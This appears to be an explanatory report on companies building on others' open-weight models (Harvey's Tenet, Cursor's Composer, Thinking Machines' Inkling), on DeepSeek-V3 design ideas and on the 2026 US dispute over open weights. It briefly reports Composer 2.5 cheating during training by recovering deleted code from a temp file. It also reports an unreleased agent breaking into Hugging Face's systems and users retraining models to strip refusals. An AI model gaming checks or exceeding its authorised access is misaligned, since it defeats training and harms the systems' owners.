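Harvey, an American company that makes software for lawyers, took a similar approach with less computation. For years it had sent customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*. In August 2026 it introduced Tenet, a research preview based on Kimi K3, even though OpenAI is one of its investors.

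Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes about 1,750 simulated legal tasks. In each, the model receives a short request from a senior lawyer and a set of client documents with legal problems spread across several files. Another Kimi model grades the finished work against a list of requirements written by experts. Harvey says it used no customer data, whereas Cursor also trains on its users' reactions to Composer's work.

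Harvey trained K3 using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains two much smaller sets of numbers added to each block. A block with 7,000 rows and 7,000 columns has 49 million weights. At the size Harvey chose, the additions to that block would have about 900,000 numbers, less than 2% as many.

This kept the project affordable. Harvey used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months. That would cost $1.1 million at the B200 rental price of $4.99 an hour per chip, and probably somewhat more for B300s. Retraining all of K3 in the usual way would have taken more than 150 chips for memory alone, plus others to run the simulated tasks.

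Tenet completed almost twice as many tasks as K3 on the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which Harvey designed:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| LAB, tasks that meet every requirement | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts, tasks that meet every requirement | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| Average cost per LAB task | $5.62 | $5.92 |

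The scores and costs come from Fireworks AI, which trained Tenet with Harvey. Dividing the cost by the share of completed tasks gives about $52 per completed task for K3 and $30 for Tenet.

A LAB task has about 50 requirements on average, and a model fails the task if it misses any of them, so a small improvement in how often it meets each requirement can raise its score a lot. If the requirements were independent, going from meeting each one 95.7% of the time to 96.8% would raise the share of tasks completed from 11% to 20%.

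Some of the other gains are weaker than they look. Harvey used only 50 tasks for LAB Contracts, so each task is worth two percentage points. On APEX Agents, Harvey ran Tenet with Harvey's own tools but used a published score for K3. K3 scored 67.5% when Harvey gave it the same tools, so the tools account for more than half of the 15-point difference. Redline Bench is better evidence, because Tenet ran with that test's standard tools and had never trained on its tasks.

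LAB scores also vary with the test conditions. Moonshot AI reports that the unmodified K3 completed 26.7% of tasks when Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark. That is higher than Tenet's score in Harvey's own test, but the two results cannot be compared directly because Artificial Analysis used different tools and a different grader.

Harvey has also retrained models from other developers. It adapted GLM-5.2 to review documents in company takeovers and to extract information from large sets of files. It adapted Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to search a law firm's past work. Harvey worked with Baseten and two other companies on these projects. Using several base models makes Harvey less dependent on Moonshot, although all of them come from Chinese developers.

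Other companies also use Cursor's approach. Wu (2026), in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says that Cognition, an American maker of coding agents, and the British start-up Cosine both built their main coding models by applying large-scale reinforcement learning to Kimi models. Wu gives no scores or costs for either, so it is unclear how well the approach works for them.

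### From Kimi to Grok

In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, another large improvement. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says this model also started from K2.5. Cursor trained it on 25 times as many artificial tasks as before. In one type, an agent removed a feature from a working program and the model had to rebuild it. The model sometimes cheated, for example by recovering a deleted part of the program from a leftover temporary file.

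On a harder version of CursorBench, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%, up from 52.2% for Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the weekly AI newsletter *The Batch*, reports independent results from Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. Composer 2.5 scored 63, behind Claude Opus 4.7 (67) and GPT-5.5 (65), each at a high setting in its developer's own tool. The fast version of Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus.

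Robinson said in his March post that Cursor already planned to stop building on other firms' weights, and in May the company announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, Robinson (2026) explains that Cursor wanted a bigger and smarter model, useful for more than coding, and control over every part of its training. More reinforcement learning can't make K2.5 bigger, and Cursor had no say in what the model learned when Moonshot pretrained it.

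The new model needed far more computing power than Cursor had. Cursor's *Composer* says the company's own training accounts for 85% of the computation behind Composer 2.5, and that the larger model would use ten times the total. If the remaining 15% is the 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations estimated for Kimi K2 and K2.5, the amounts are:

| Model | Total operations | Cost at Olmo 3's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, pretraining only | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | $11 million |
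| Composer 2 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | $43 million |
| Composer 2.5 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | $72 million |
| Planned larger model | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | $720 million |

At Olmo 3's training speed, 20,000 H100s would take about two years to train the planned model. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre has the equivalent of a million H100s and could do the same work in about 15 days.

Cursor got access to those chips by joining SpaceX. SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion in April and completed the purchase on 14 August, according to tbreak. *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reports that SpaceX renamed the program Grok Build on 30 November, although customers can still use other developers' models in it.

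The partnership has produced new models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 in July. Cursor says it trained this model jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of data from Cursor's product. Grok 4.6 followed in August and matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' main index.

Grok 4.5 may be the larger model that Cursor promised in May. SpaceX said in June that it had been training a model with Cursor for several months and would release it soon. But in December, Cursor's Composer page still described the larger model as in training, so either the page is out of date or the model has yet to be released.

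Cursor used another firm's weights mainly as a first step, to have a competitive model while it learned to train on a large scale. Composer 2.5, which runs on K2.5, had become the most popular model in Cursor's program by the time of Robinson's talk, and Cursor still sells it as its most economical coding model. At eight input tokens for every output token, it costs $0.72 per million tokens, compared with $2.44 for Grok 4.6. A company can therefore keep using a model built on another firm's weights for routine work after it has found the computing power to train a stronger one.

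Few companies can follow Cursor to a data centre like Colossus 2. Harvey trained Tenet on about 150 chips, so it will probably need other developers' weights for much longer. Harvey can keep using K3, but if Moonshot stops releasing its best models or makes the terms too expensive, Harvey will have to find another open model to build on or go back to paying for closed ones.

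## Borrowing designs and data instead of weights: Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released the weights of its model Inkling on 15 July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. It pretrained Inkling itself rather than building on another firm's weights as Cursor and Harvey had, but it relied on other developers' open releases for part of the design and some of the training examples.

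### What Thinking Machines took and what it did itself

Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token. Thinking Machines Lab writes in its launch post that the expert design "largely follows DeepSeek-V3". As in DeepSeek-V3, each expert layer has 256 experts that process only some tokens, and Inkling uses DeepSeek's method for sharing work among them.

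The company also borrowed data by fine-tuning Inkling, after pretraining, on examples written by open-weight models, of which it names only Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It doesn't say how many examples it used, but says this step took a small fraction of the computation after pretraining. Most of the rest went into reinforcement learning.

A small amount of borrowed data can still matter, because reinforcement learning works poorly on a model that almost never succeeds. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task and the software compares their scores. If all 16 fail, the scores are the same and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If fine-tuning on another model's answers raises its success rate to 20%, that chance becomes 97%.

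Thinking Machines did most of the expensive work itself. It pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

At Olmo 3's cost per operation, this comes to about $20 million. The model then made more than 30 million attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, about six times as many as in DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2.5-32B.

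Inkling also differs from DeepSeek's design. Most of its layers process only recent text, while one in six processes all of it. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes two other unusual features: a different way of recording how far apart tokens are, and small filters that combine each token with the few before it. Thinking Machines trained the image and audio parts from scratch.

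Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares the result with other open models:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Inkling | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only (difficult academic questions) | 29.4% | 29.7% | 40.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.9% | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 76.8% | 77.6% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 51.3% | 63.8% | 82.7% |

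On three of four tests, Inkling roughly matches the model that supplied some of its training examples. It beats that model on the fourth, though Inkling ran that test with Thinking Machines' own tools. It trails GLM-5.2 on all four. Thinking Machines says Inkling is not the strongest model available and presents it as a good base for customers to fine-tune.

Two weeks later the company released Inkling-Small, which has only 12 billion active parameters. It scored 40 on Artificial Analysis' main index, against 41 for Inkling, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). The company credits better pretraining data and methods, which it has not described in detail.

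### How DeepSeek-V3 works

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and explained its design in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Several features of that design make a very large model cheaper to train or run.

One is multi-head latent attention (MLA), which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. To write each new token, a model uses numbers it has stored for every earlier token. Each layer of V3 has 128 attention heads, which capture different relationships between tokens. In the standard design, each head would store two lists of 128 numbers per token. MLA instead stores one compressed list of 512 numbers for all the heads, plus 64 numbers that record position.

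| | Standard attention | MLA |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored per token in each layer | 128 × 2 × 128 = 32,768 | 512 + 64 = 576 |
| Memory for 128,000 tokens in 61 layers, at 16 bits | 512 GB | 9 GB |

A host could therefore serve many more users on the same chips. Other designs also save memory, including Inkling's, which doesn't use MLA.

V3's expert layers contain many small experts instead of a few large ones. For each token, a part of the model called the router scores all 256 experts and picks the top eight, which allows about 400 trillion possible combinations. A ninth, shared expert processes every token.

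The router tends to overuse some experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Developers used to discourage this by adding a penalty to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bonus instead:

Selection score = router's score + bonus

After each training step, the software lowers the bonus of every overused expert by 0.001 and raises the bonus of every underused one by the same amount. If an overused expert scores 0.60 for a token and an underused one scores 0.59, the gap shrinks by 0.002 per step, and the underused expert ranks higher after six steps. The bonus affects only which experts the router selects. The weight given to each expert's output still depends on the original score, so balancing the work interferes less with what the model learns.

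DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict two tokens ahead instead of one. It did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. The chips spent about as long exchanging data as doing the calculations, so another program, DualPipe, made them do both at once.

### The experiments a copier can skip

DeepSeek tested several of these features by training pairs of models, one with the feature and one without. The table gives the results for the larger pair, which had 229 billion parameters. The costs are estimates based on what DeepSeek paid per operation to pretrain V3, assuming each comparison needed its own runs.

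| Feature | Training per model | Result | Estimated cost, both sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus instead of penalty | 578 billion tokens | HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 40.2% to 46.3% | $300,000 |
| Predicting two tokens | 540 billion tokens | HumanEval rose from 44.5% to 53.7% | $280,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | About 1 trillion tokens | Loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version | $450,000 |

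The total of about $1 million is roughly a fifth of the $5.3 million that DeepSeek reports for pretraining V3. The $1 million leaves out salaries, earlier work on MLA and failed ideas. DeepSeek also excludes research and preliminary experiments from its published training cost.

The gains were uneven, and both the bonus and two-token prediction slightly lowered the larger model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In smaller experiments, a penalty calculated over a whole batch of text worked as well as the bonus. This result is also useful to developers copying the design, because it shows which details probably don't matter much.

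The report also gives the number and size of the layers, the learning rate at each stage and the amount of text per training step. A rival can start from these settings and spend its own research budget on something else.

### Kimi K2, Mistral Large 3 and GLM-5

Moonshot did this with Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. Shaowei Liu, an engineer at the company, wrote that Moonshot tested many alternatives to V3's design before training K2, and the best only matched it. K2 already involved two large risks, a new training algorithm called Muon and a bigger model, so the team didn't want to add an untested design.

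Moonshot kept V3's structure and changed four settings. The two most important were the number of experts and the number of attention heads, as Moonshot explains in *Kimi K2* (2025):

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts per layer, excluding the shared one | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
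| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |

Moonshot's small-scale tests suggested that a model with 256 experts would need 1.15 times as much computation as one with 384 to reach the same loss. The extra experts take up about 2.5 GB more memory per chip in Liu's example, but halving the attention heads from 128 to 64 saved 5 GB. Keeping 128 heads would have lowered the loss by 0.5–1.2%, but raised the computation needed to run the model on 128,000 tokens by 83%.

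These tests were cheap. Those on attention heads used at most 9 × 10²⁰ operations each, or about $1,700 at Olmo 3's rate. The larger danger is that a method that works in a small model may fail in a big one. Muon did well in Moonshot's earlier tests, but in a model with 53 billion parameters, some values inside the attention layers grew past 1,000, which can ruin a training run. Moonshot had to invent a correction before it could train K2. It avoided similar surprises in the rest of the design by copying V3.

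The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025). Red Hat's *About Mistral 3 large language models* describes its design as similar to DeepSeek-V3's, but with fewer and larger experts, four of which process each token. When a user asked whether llama.cpp could support the model, a developer replied in the discussion *Mistral 3 large* that it was essentially V3's architecture with renamed parts and added vision, and that support might not be hard to add. A company that copies a popular design can therefore benefit from software that others wrote to run the original.

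Zhipu AI borrowed a later DeepSeek feature, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, for GLM-5. It compares each token with a selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them. Zhipu reports in *GLM-5* (2026) that this cuts the computation for attention on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Zhipu added the feature near the end of training and needed 20 billion tokens to adapt the model, while DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion for V3.2. After the same fine-tuning, the new version performed as well as one with MLA. Zhipu may have saved effort because DeepSeek had already shown that the conversion worked, though DeepSeek may also have used far more text than it needed.

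By August 2026, small experts and some form of load balancing had become standard in large models. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) places DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 in the same main line of development, despite differences in how they use shared experts and balance load.

### GRPO needs less memory

DeepSeek's training method GRPO, which the Qwen researchers used in their tests of random rewards, has spread even more widely. The company introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is likely to score. GRPO doesn't need the second model because it compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same question.

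Training a 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 GB of memory, and a second model of the same size would double that. GRPO doesn't need the second model, so it reduces the minimum from three H100 chips to two, before counting memory for the text and other copies of the model. However, the model has to write more answers to each question, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

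Other researchers have adapted the formula. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) changes how it averages over tokens, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) adjusts it for models that use tools to solve mathematics problems. Cursor removed one step from it when training Composer 2.

### Which of these benefits required the weights

Most of this borrowing did not depend on downloadable weights. Moonshot could have built K2's layers from DeepSeek's technical report. Liu says Moonshot took its method of spreading experts across chips from that report and a talk. GRPO is a formula that any competent team can program from the paper.

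| What the rival used | Was a paper or code enough? | What the weights added |
|---|---|---|
| V3's expert design and MLA | Yes | Outsiders could check the model's quality and running costs |
| GRPO | Yes | Researchers had models to try it on |
| Kimi K2.5's answers | No | Anyone with enough chips could generate them |
| Software for running V3-style models | Partly | Users had a reason to write and improve it |

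The weights made DeepSeek's claims more credible, because a developer about to spend millions of dollars on a design can test the finished model instead of relying on the inventor's scores. Liu cites V3's record at large scale as a reason for copying its design.

Thinking Machines needed a working model to generate its examples, because no paper could supply them. It doesn't say whether it ran Kimi K2.5 itself or bought the examples from a host, though it could have done either. A developer that keeps its weights private can limit how much a rival buys or forbid this use in its terms, as Databricks does for the Kimi models it hosts, but it is much harder to stop a company that already has the weights.

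Thinking Machines has shared less about its own data. Its model card says only that the data came from public sources, third parties and artificial generation. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) writes that the card is much shorter than he expects from American laboratories and that the separate document on training data contains almost nothing of interest. A rival can study Inkling's design and use the model to generate examples, but cannot copy the mix of text it was trained on.

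### Why large developers gain the most

A better design cuts training costs by a percentage, so it is worth more to a developer with a larger budget. If Moonshot's estimate for the extra experts holds at other sizes, they would reduce the cost of a $23 million run to $20 million and a university group's $11,500 run to $10,000. Avoiding a failed run also matters more when the run is expensive.

The borrower still has to pay for that training run. Training K2 on its first 15.5 trillion tokens would cost about $5.5 million at Olmo 3's rate. Mistral trained its model on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Base 2512*. At $2 an hour each, those chips would cost $4.3 million a month, and H200s probably rent for more. SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines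 had raised large sums and formed a partnership with Nvidia in the year before Inkling. The company trained Inkling on Nvidia's GB300 systems.

A company that cannot afford pretraining gains little from knowing how to balance 256 experts in a mixture-of-experts model. It gains more from downloading the finished weights, as Harvey did for Tenet. Small groups do benefit from GRPO, however, because it makes reinforcement learning cheaper for them too.

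Large developers that release their work can also borrow from each other. Moonshot's Kimi K3 still uses MLA, a DeepSeek design, in 24 of its 93 layers, according to SGLang's *Kimi K3*. It also compresses the data sent to its experts in essentially the same way as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Moonshot therefore took ideas from both companies, and its own K2.5 helped Thinking Machines train a competing model.

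## Who pays for open weights and who defends them

Moonshot and Mistral could borrow DeepSeek's design because DeepSeek had already paid to develop it. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* reports that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025 that he would not give away a model that had cost him billions to build. Companies that give models away usually have another source of money. IBM sells consulting and software around its Granite models, while Alibaba and Google use theirs to attract cloud customers. Start-ups such as Moonshot rely on investors, and Chinese developers also get state support, including from an $8 billion national fund.

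Meta and Nvidia can both pay for open models out of the profits from other products, but they expect different things in return.

### Meta's reasons for releasing Llama

Meta makes most of its money from advertising. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) quotes the company's 2024 explanation that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". It also cites chief executive Mark Zuckerberg as saying that the main purpose of releasing Llama was to gain market share and build an ecosystem around Meta. If outside developers find Llama's faults or make it cheaper to run, Meta can use their improvements in its own apps. A good free model also limits what OpenAI and Google can charge for theirs, and Meta loses no revenue from those lower prices as long as it doesn't sell access to its own models.

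Meta did not want to help its largest rivals, however. Under the Llama 2 licence, a company needed Meta's permission to use the model if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out. This clause restricted companies like Google but not universities or start-ups.

Meta has since become slower and more selective about releasing weights. It published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, published Llama 3.1's 96 days after the announcement, and never published those of Behemoth, the largest of the later Llama models. In spring 2026 it withheld the weights of the first Muse Spark. In August it promised the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Muse Spark, and in October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open but not those of its strongest model.

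The licence has also changed. Muse Spark Open's clause for hosts applies from $20 million in revenue, so it affects most large hosts and not just a few giants, possibly because Meta has begun to offer developers access to its models through its own service. Hosts compete with that service, so the explanation Meta gave in 2024 no longer fully applies.

### Why free models sell chips

Nvidia's motive is simpler. It sells the hardware that models run on, and open weights create many smaller buyers, including hosts, banks and universities, most of which can't design their own chips. If a few giant developers ran all the models, they could bargain hard with Nvidia or design their own chips, as Google does.

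If Nvidia keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar of sales after direct costs, $5 million in extra chip sales would cover the estimated $3.5 million cost of pretraining Nemotron 3 Super. News reports have put Nvidia's total commitment to open models at $26 billion. If that figure is right, Nvidia would need about $37 billion in extra sales to break even at the same margin. Spending on that scale makes sense only if open models enlarge the whole market for chips.

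Nvidia has released many models for this purpose. Besides the Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models, RedMonk counts 19 Nvidia models under OpenMDW, a licence the Linux Foundation designed for AI models. Nvidia also pays for other companies' releases. It has invested about $800 million in the American start-up Reflection AI (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). In October Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active.

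Hosting companies that compete with Meta's own service can take sales from Meta, but they are also Nvidia's customers. Nvidia therefore has a more lasting reason than Meta to support open weights, as long as people run the models on its chips rather than AMD's or Huawei's.

### Do later benefits cover the cost?

Jamison and Yu, economists working with the University of Florida, tried to determine whether immediate benefits are enough to explain why developers release so much. They collected data on 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, covering July 2023 to October 2025. They measured adoption by the number of derivatives on Hugging Face each month, and quality by Artificial Analysis' index, on a scale of 0 to 1.

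They also scored each model's openness, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 point each for its weights, licence, data, design, ease of fine-tuning and ease of running. Llama 3.1 70B lost half a point each for its licence and data, so its average is 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83.

In their economic model, a developer first decides how open to make a release, and other people then choose which model to adapt. More openness can attract more users, whose work helps the developer improve its next model. It also makes copying easier for rivals. A rational developer would therefore keep opening up until a little more openness cost as much as it brought in:

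Cost of a little more openness = short-term benefit + long-term benefit

Jamison and Yu estimate that the short-term benefit covers less than half the cost, and conclude that developers are mainly investing in future models. In their data, having 100 more derivatives of a model was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the quality of its successor.

The result depends heavily on the cost of openness, which no company publishes. To estimate it, the economists assumed that each adopter was worth 2.5 units to the developer and that developers cared only about the short term. They then chose the cost that best matched the openness they observed. With this cost fixed, they estimated both benefits from the data. Their estimate of each adopter's short-term value was 0.03, about one eightieth of the value they had assumed.

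The cost therefore comes from an assumption that the result contradicts. Jamison and Yu could in principle put the new value back into the first step and repeat the process until the two agreed, but they report that this is unstable. One reason is that the short-term and long-term benefits rise and fall almost together, which makes them hard to separate. They tried two other starting values instead:

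| Assumed value of an adopter | Resulting cost coefficient | Estimated short-term value | Estimated long-term coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00155 | 0.0000009 | 0.046 |
| 2.5 | 105.41 | 0.030 | 1,724 |
| 5 | 210.87 | 0.061 | 3,449 |

Raising the assumed value from 2.5 to 5 doubles every other number, which is harmless because the units are arbitrary. Scaling the same way, an assumed value of 1 should have given a cost coefficient of about 42, but the result was tens of thousands of times smaller. In all three cases the short-term value is far below the assumed value, and Jamison and Yu say the long-term benefit is still larger. This gives some support to the direction of their finding, but "less than half" is not a reliable measurement.

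The equation also assumes that developers chose the right amount of openness. If Meta released more than was in its own interest, the calculation would count that mistake as a long-term benefit.

The openness scores also have problems. Every model in the data has downloadable weights, so the study compares more open releases with less open ones and cannot show why a company releases weights at all. The scoring rules give full marks for an MIT licence, but DeepSeek-R1, which has one, received only half marks. Large models also lose points for being hard to run, so the scores partly measure size.

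This could help to explain an odd result about adoption:

Effect of openness on adoption = 6.45 − 14.92 × quality

The effect is positive for the median model, which has a quality of 0.17, but negative for models with a quality above 0.43. The best model in the data reached 0.575. The long-term benefit also comes from having more users, so under the equation, developers of the best open models have no reason to make them more open. The equation therefore cannot explain the releases that matter most to rivals.

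Alibaba was the only developer with a clear short-term benefit, which fits a company that sells cloud services around its models. Meta's benefit was too small to distinguish from zero. The study's data includes neither Nvidia nor chip sales, so it can't be used to test Nvidia's motive.

### How Kimi K3 started the dispute

In July 2026 American companies had to take a public position on open weights. Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3, which RedMonk judges comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 at roughly half the cost. American businesses were already using many Chinese models. According to a report cited by RedMonk, these models' share of business use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in summer 2026, though OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all businesses.

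On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the government might ban the most advanced Chinese models, and that a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Bessent then threatened sanctions. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and of using restricted Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it.

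Small companies objected first. The Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, called a ban "an existential threat" to hundreds of companies that use open models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Larger companies followed on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), in which they asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. Their main economic argument is that open weights create competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as among model developers.

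### Who signed the letter

The letter's first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) points out that these three had the most to gain from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and by the end of the week the letter had 235 signatories. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

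The positions mostly match the companies' businesses:

| Business | Some of the signatories | What they get from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | More customers who run models themselves |
| Clouds and hosts | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, Fireworks, Baseten, Together | Models to sell without paying to train them |
| Software products | Cognition, Perplexity, Notion, Uber | Cheap base models and an alternative to closed ones |
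| Open-weight developers | Meta, Mistral, Reflection AI | Wider use of their own models |
| Developers with both open and closed models | Google, OpenAI | Wider use of their small models, but more competition for their best ones |

Amazon signed even though Garman would not give away an expensive model himself. These positions are consistent because a cloud company earns money from models that others have paid for. Meta, Mistral and Reflection signed although a ban on Chinese models would have removed some of their strongest competitors. They may have feared that restrictions would later spread to their own releases.

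Yang reports in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发* that although OpenAI signed the letter late, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already welcomed Huang's post about it and said he wanted the United States to win in both open and proprietary AI. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thinks OpenAI and Google joined because attention had turned to their absence. Both already released some open models, so signing committed them to little, whereas Anthropic has released none.

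Not signing the letter is weak evidence of opposition, though. Harvey, Thinking Machines and the Allen Institute didn't sign, but they all depend on open weights or publish them. A company can also support the letter without opening its own main product. According to IT168's *一份联名信撕裂AI圈* (2026), Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, asked when Nvidia would open CUDA, its software for programming chips, and what Microsoft's support meant for Windows and Office.

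In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a "public good". He asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Masnick replies that these measures would ban everything that makes open models good. The first two would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so both its commercial interest and its stated safety concerns favor them. But Amodei had held his view on the risks of releasing weights for years before K3, as The Next Web notes, so it was not just a response to a cheap new rival.

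### The security objections

The letter acknowledges that open weights pose a basic security problem, because developers lose control of weights once they release them and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". A company that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can withdraw it, but Moonshot cannot withdraw K3 from people who have already downloaded it.

Users can also remove the safeguards. They can leave out separate filters like DeepSeek's, and they can train a model further to undo what it learned about refusing requests. A criminal group could use the method Perplexity used on R1 to retrain a model to help with hacking.

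A developer can try to leave out dangerous skills before release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. Constantin gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

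The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. In July, British and American government institutes had found that K3's hacking ability was well below that of other leading models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). This finding was reassuring about K3, but Moonshot announced a much more capable successor three months later.

The letter's main reply is that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. It also argues that outsiders can find faults in open models, while closed ones may fail in ways nobody outside the company can detect. An incident in July supports the first point. An unreleased OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 in its response, according to ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). RedMonk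 adds that Hugging Face had tried closed models first, but their safeguards blocked its requests.

Amodei doubts that this advantage extends to biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while a defence might take years to organise. One successful defence of a computer system is weak evidence about that risk.

Amodei does agree with the letter's supporters that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because the people likely to misuse a model are not legitimate businesses. They still disagree about when to act. The letter favours protections based on "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* also proposes tests for all models, as a possible condition of selling them in the United States. Timing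 matters more for open weights than for closed models, because by the time harm is proven it may be too late to withdraw the files.

### The distillation accusations

If Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers, a practice known as distillation, Anthropic unwillingly covered part of the cost of a model that anyone can now download.

In an April memo, Kratsios had already accused foreign companies, mainly in China, of exploiting American models, as O'Brien reports in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). US security agencies have since made similar accusations. But when Bessent threatened sanctions in July, the government had published no specific evidence, according to Caixin's *美财政部威胁制裁中国模型 硅谷200家企业联名反对* (2026). Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance.

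Proof is hard to get because a request for training data can look like any other request. In the Associated Press article *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared the search to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". He thought that American developers could detect more of these requests by sharing information.

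Anthropic described its own defences in October. Zhou reports that the company stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning, and built a system to detect large-scale copying. Anthropic says these measures cut the reasoning users could extract by 90 to 99%, and that it banned tens of thousands of accounts. It also lost some sales and risked blocking legitimate customers. If the defences work as well as Anthropic says, people will be able to judge from future Chinese models how much the earlier ones depended on distillation.

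The letter calls distillation a widely used technique and asks the government to deal with unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Amodei also supports such measures. Critics quoted by Axios consider Anthropic an awkward messenger because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

Chinese state media describe the whole dispute as protectionism. In the Global Times article *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, Zhang (2026) cites Chinese experts who said that the United States feared losing its technological monopoly and that restrictions would not stop China's progress. This does not answer the accusation of copying, but some American critics of a ban also suspected that it was really meant to protect American companies from competition.

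### Policy after the letter

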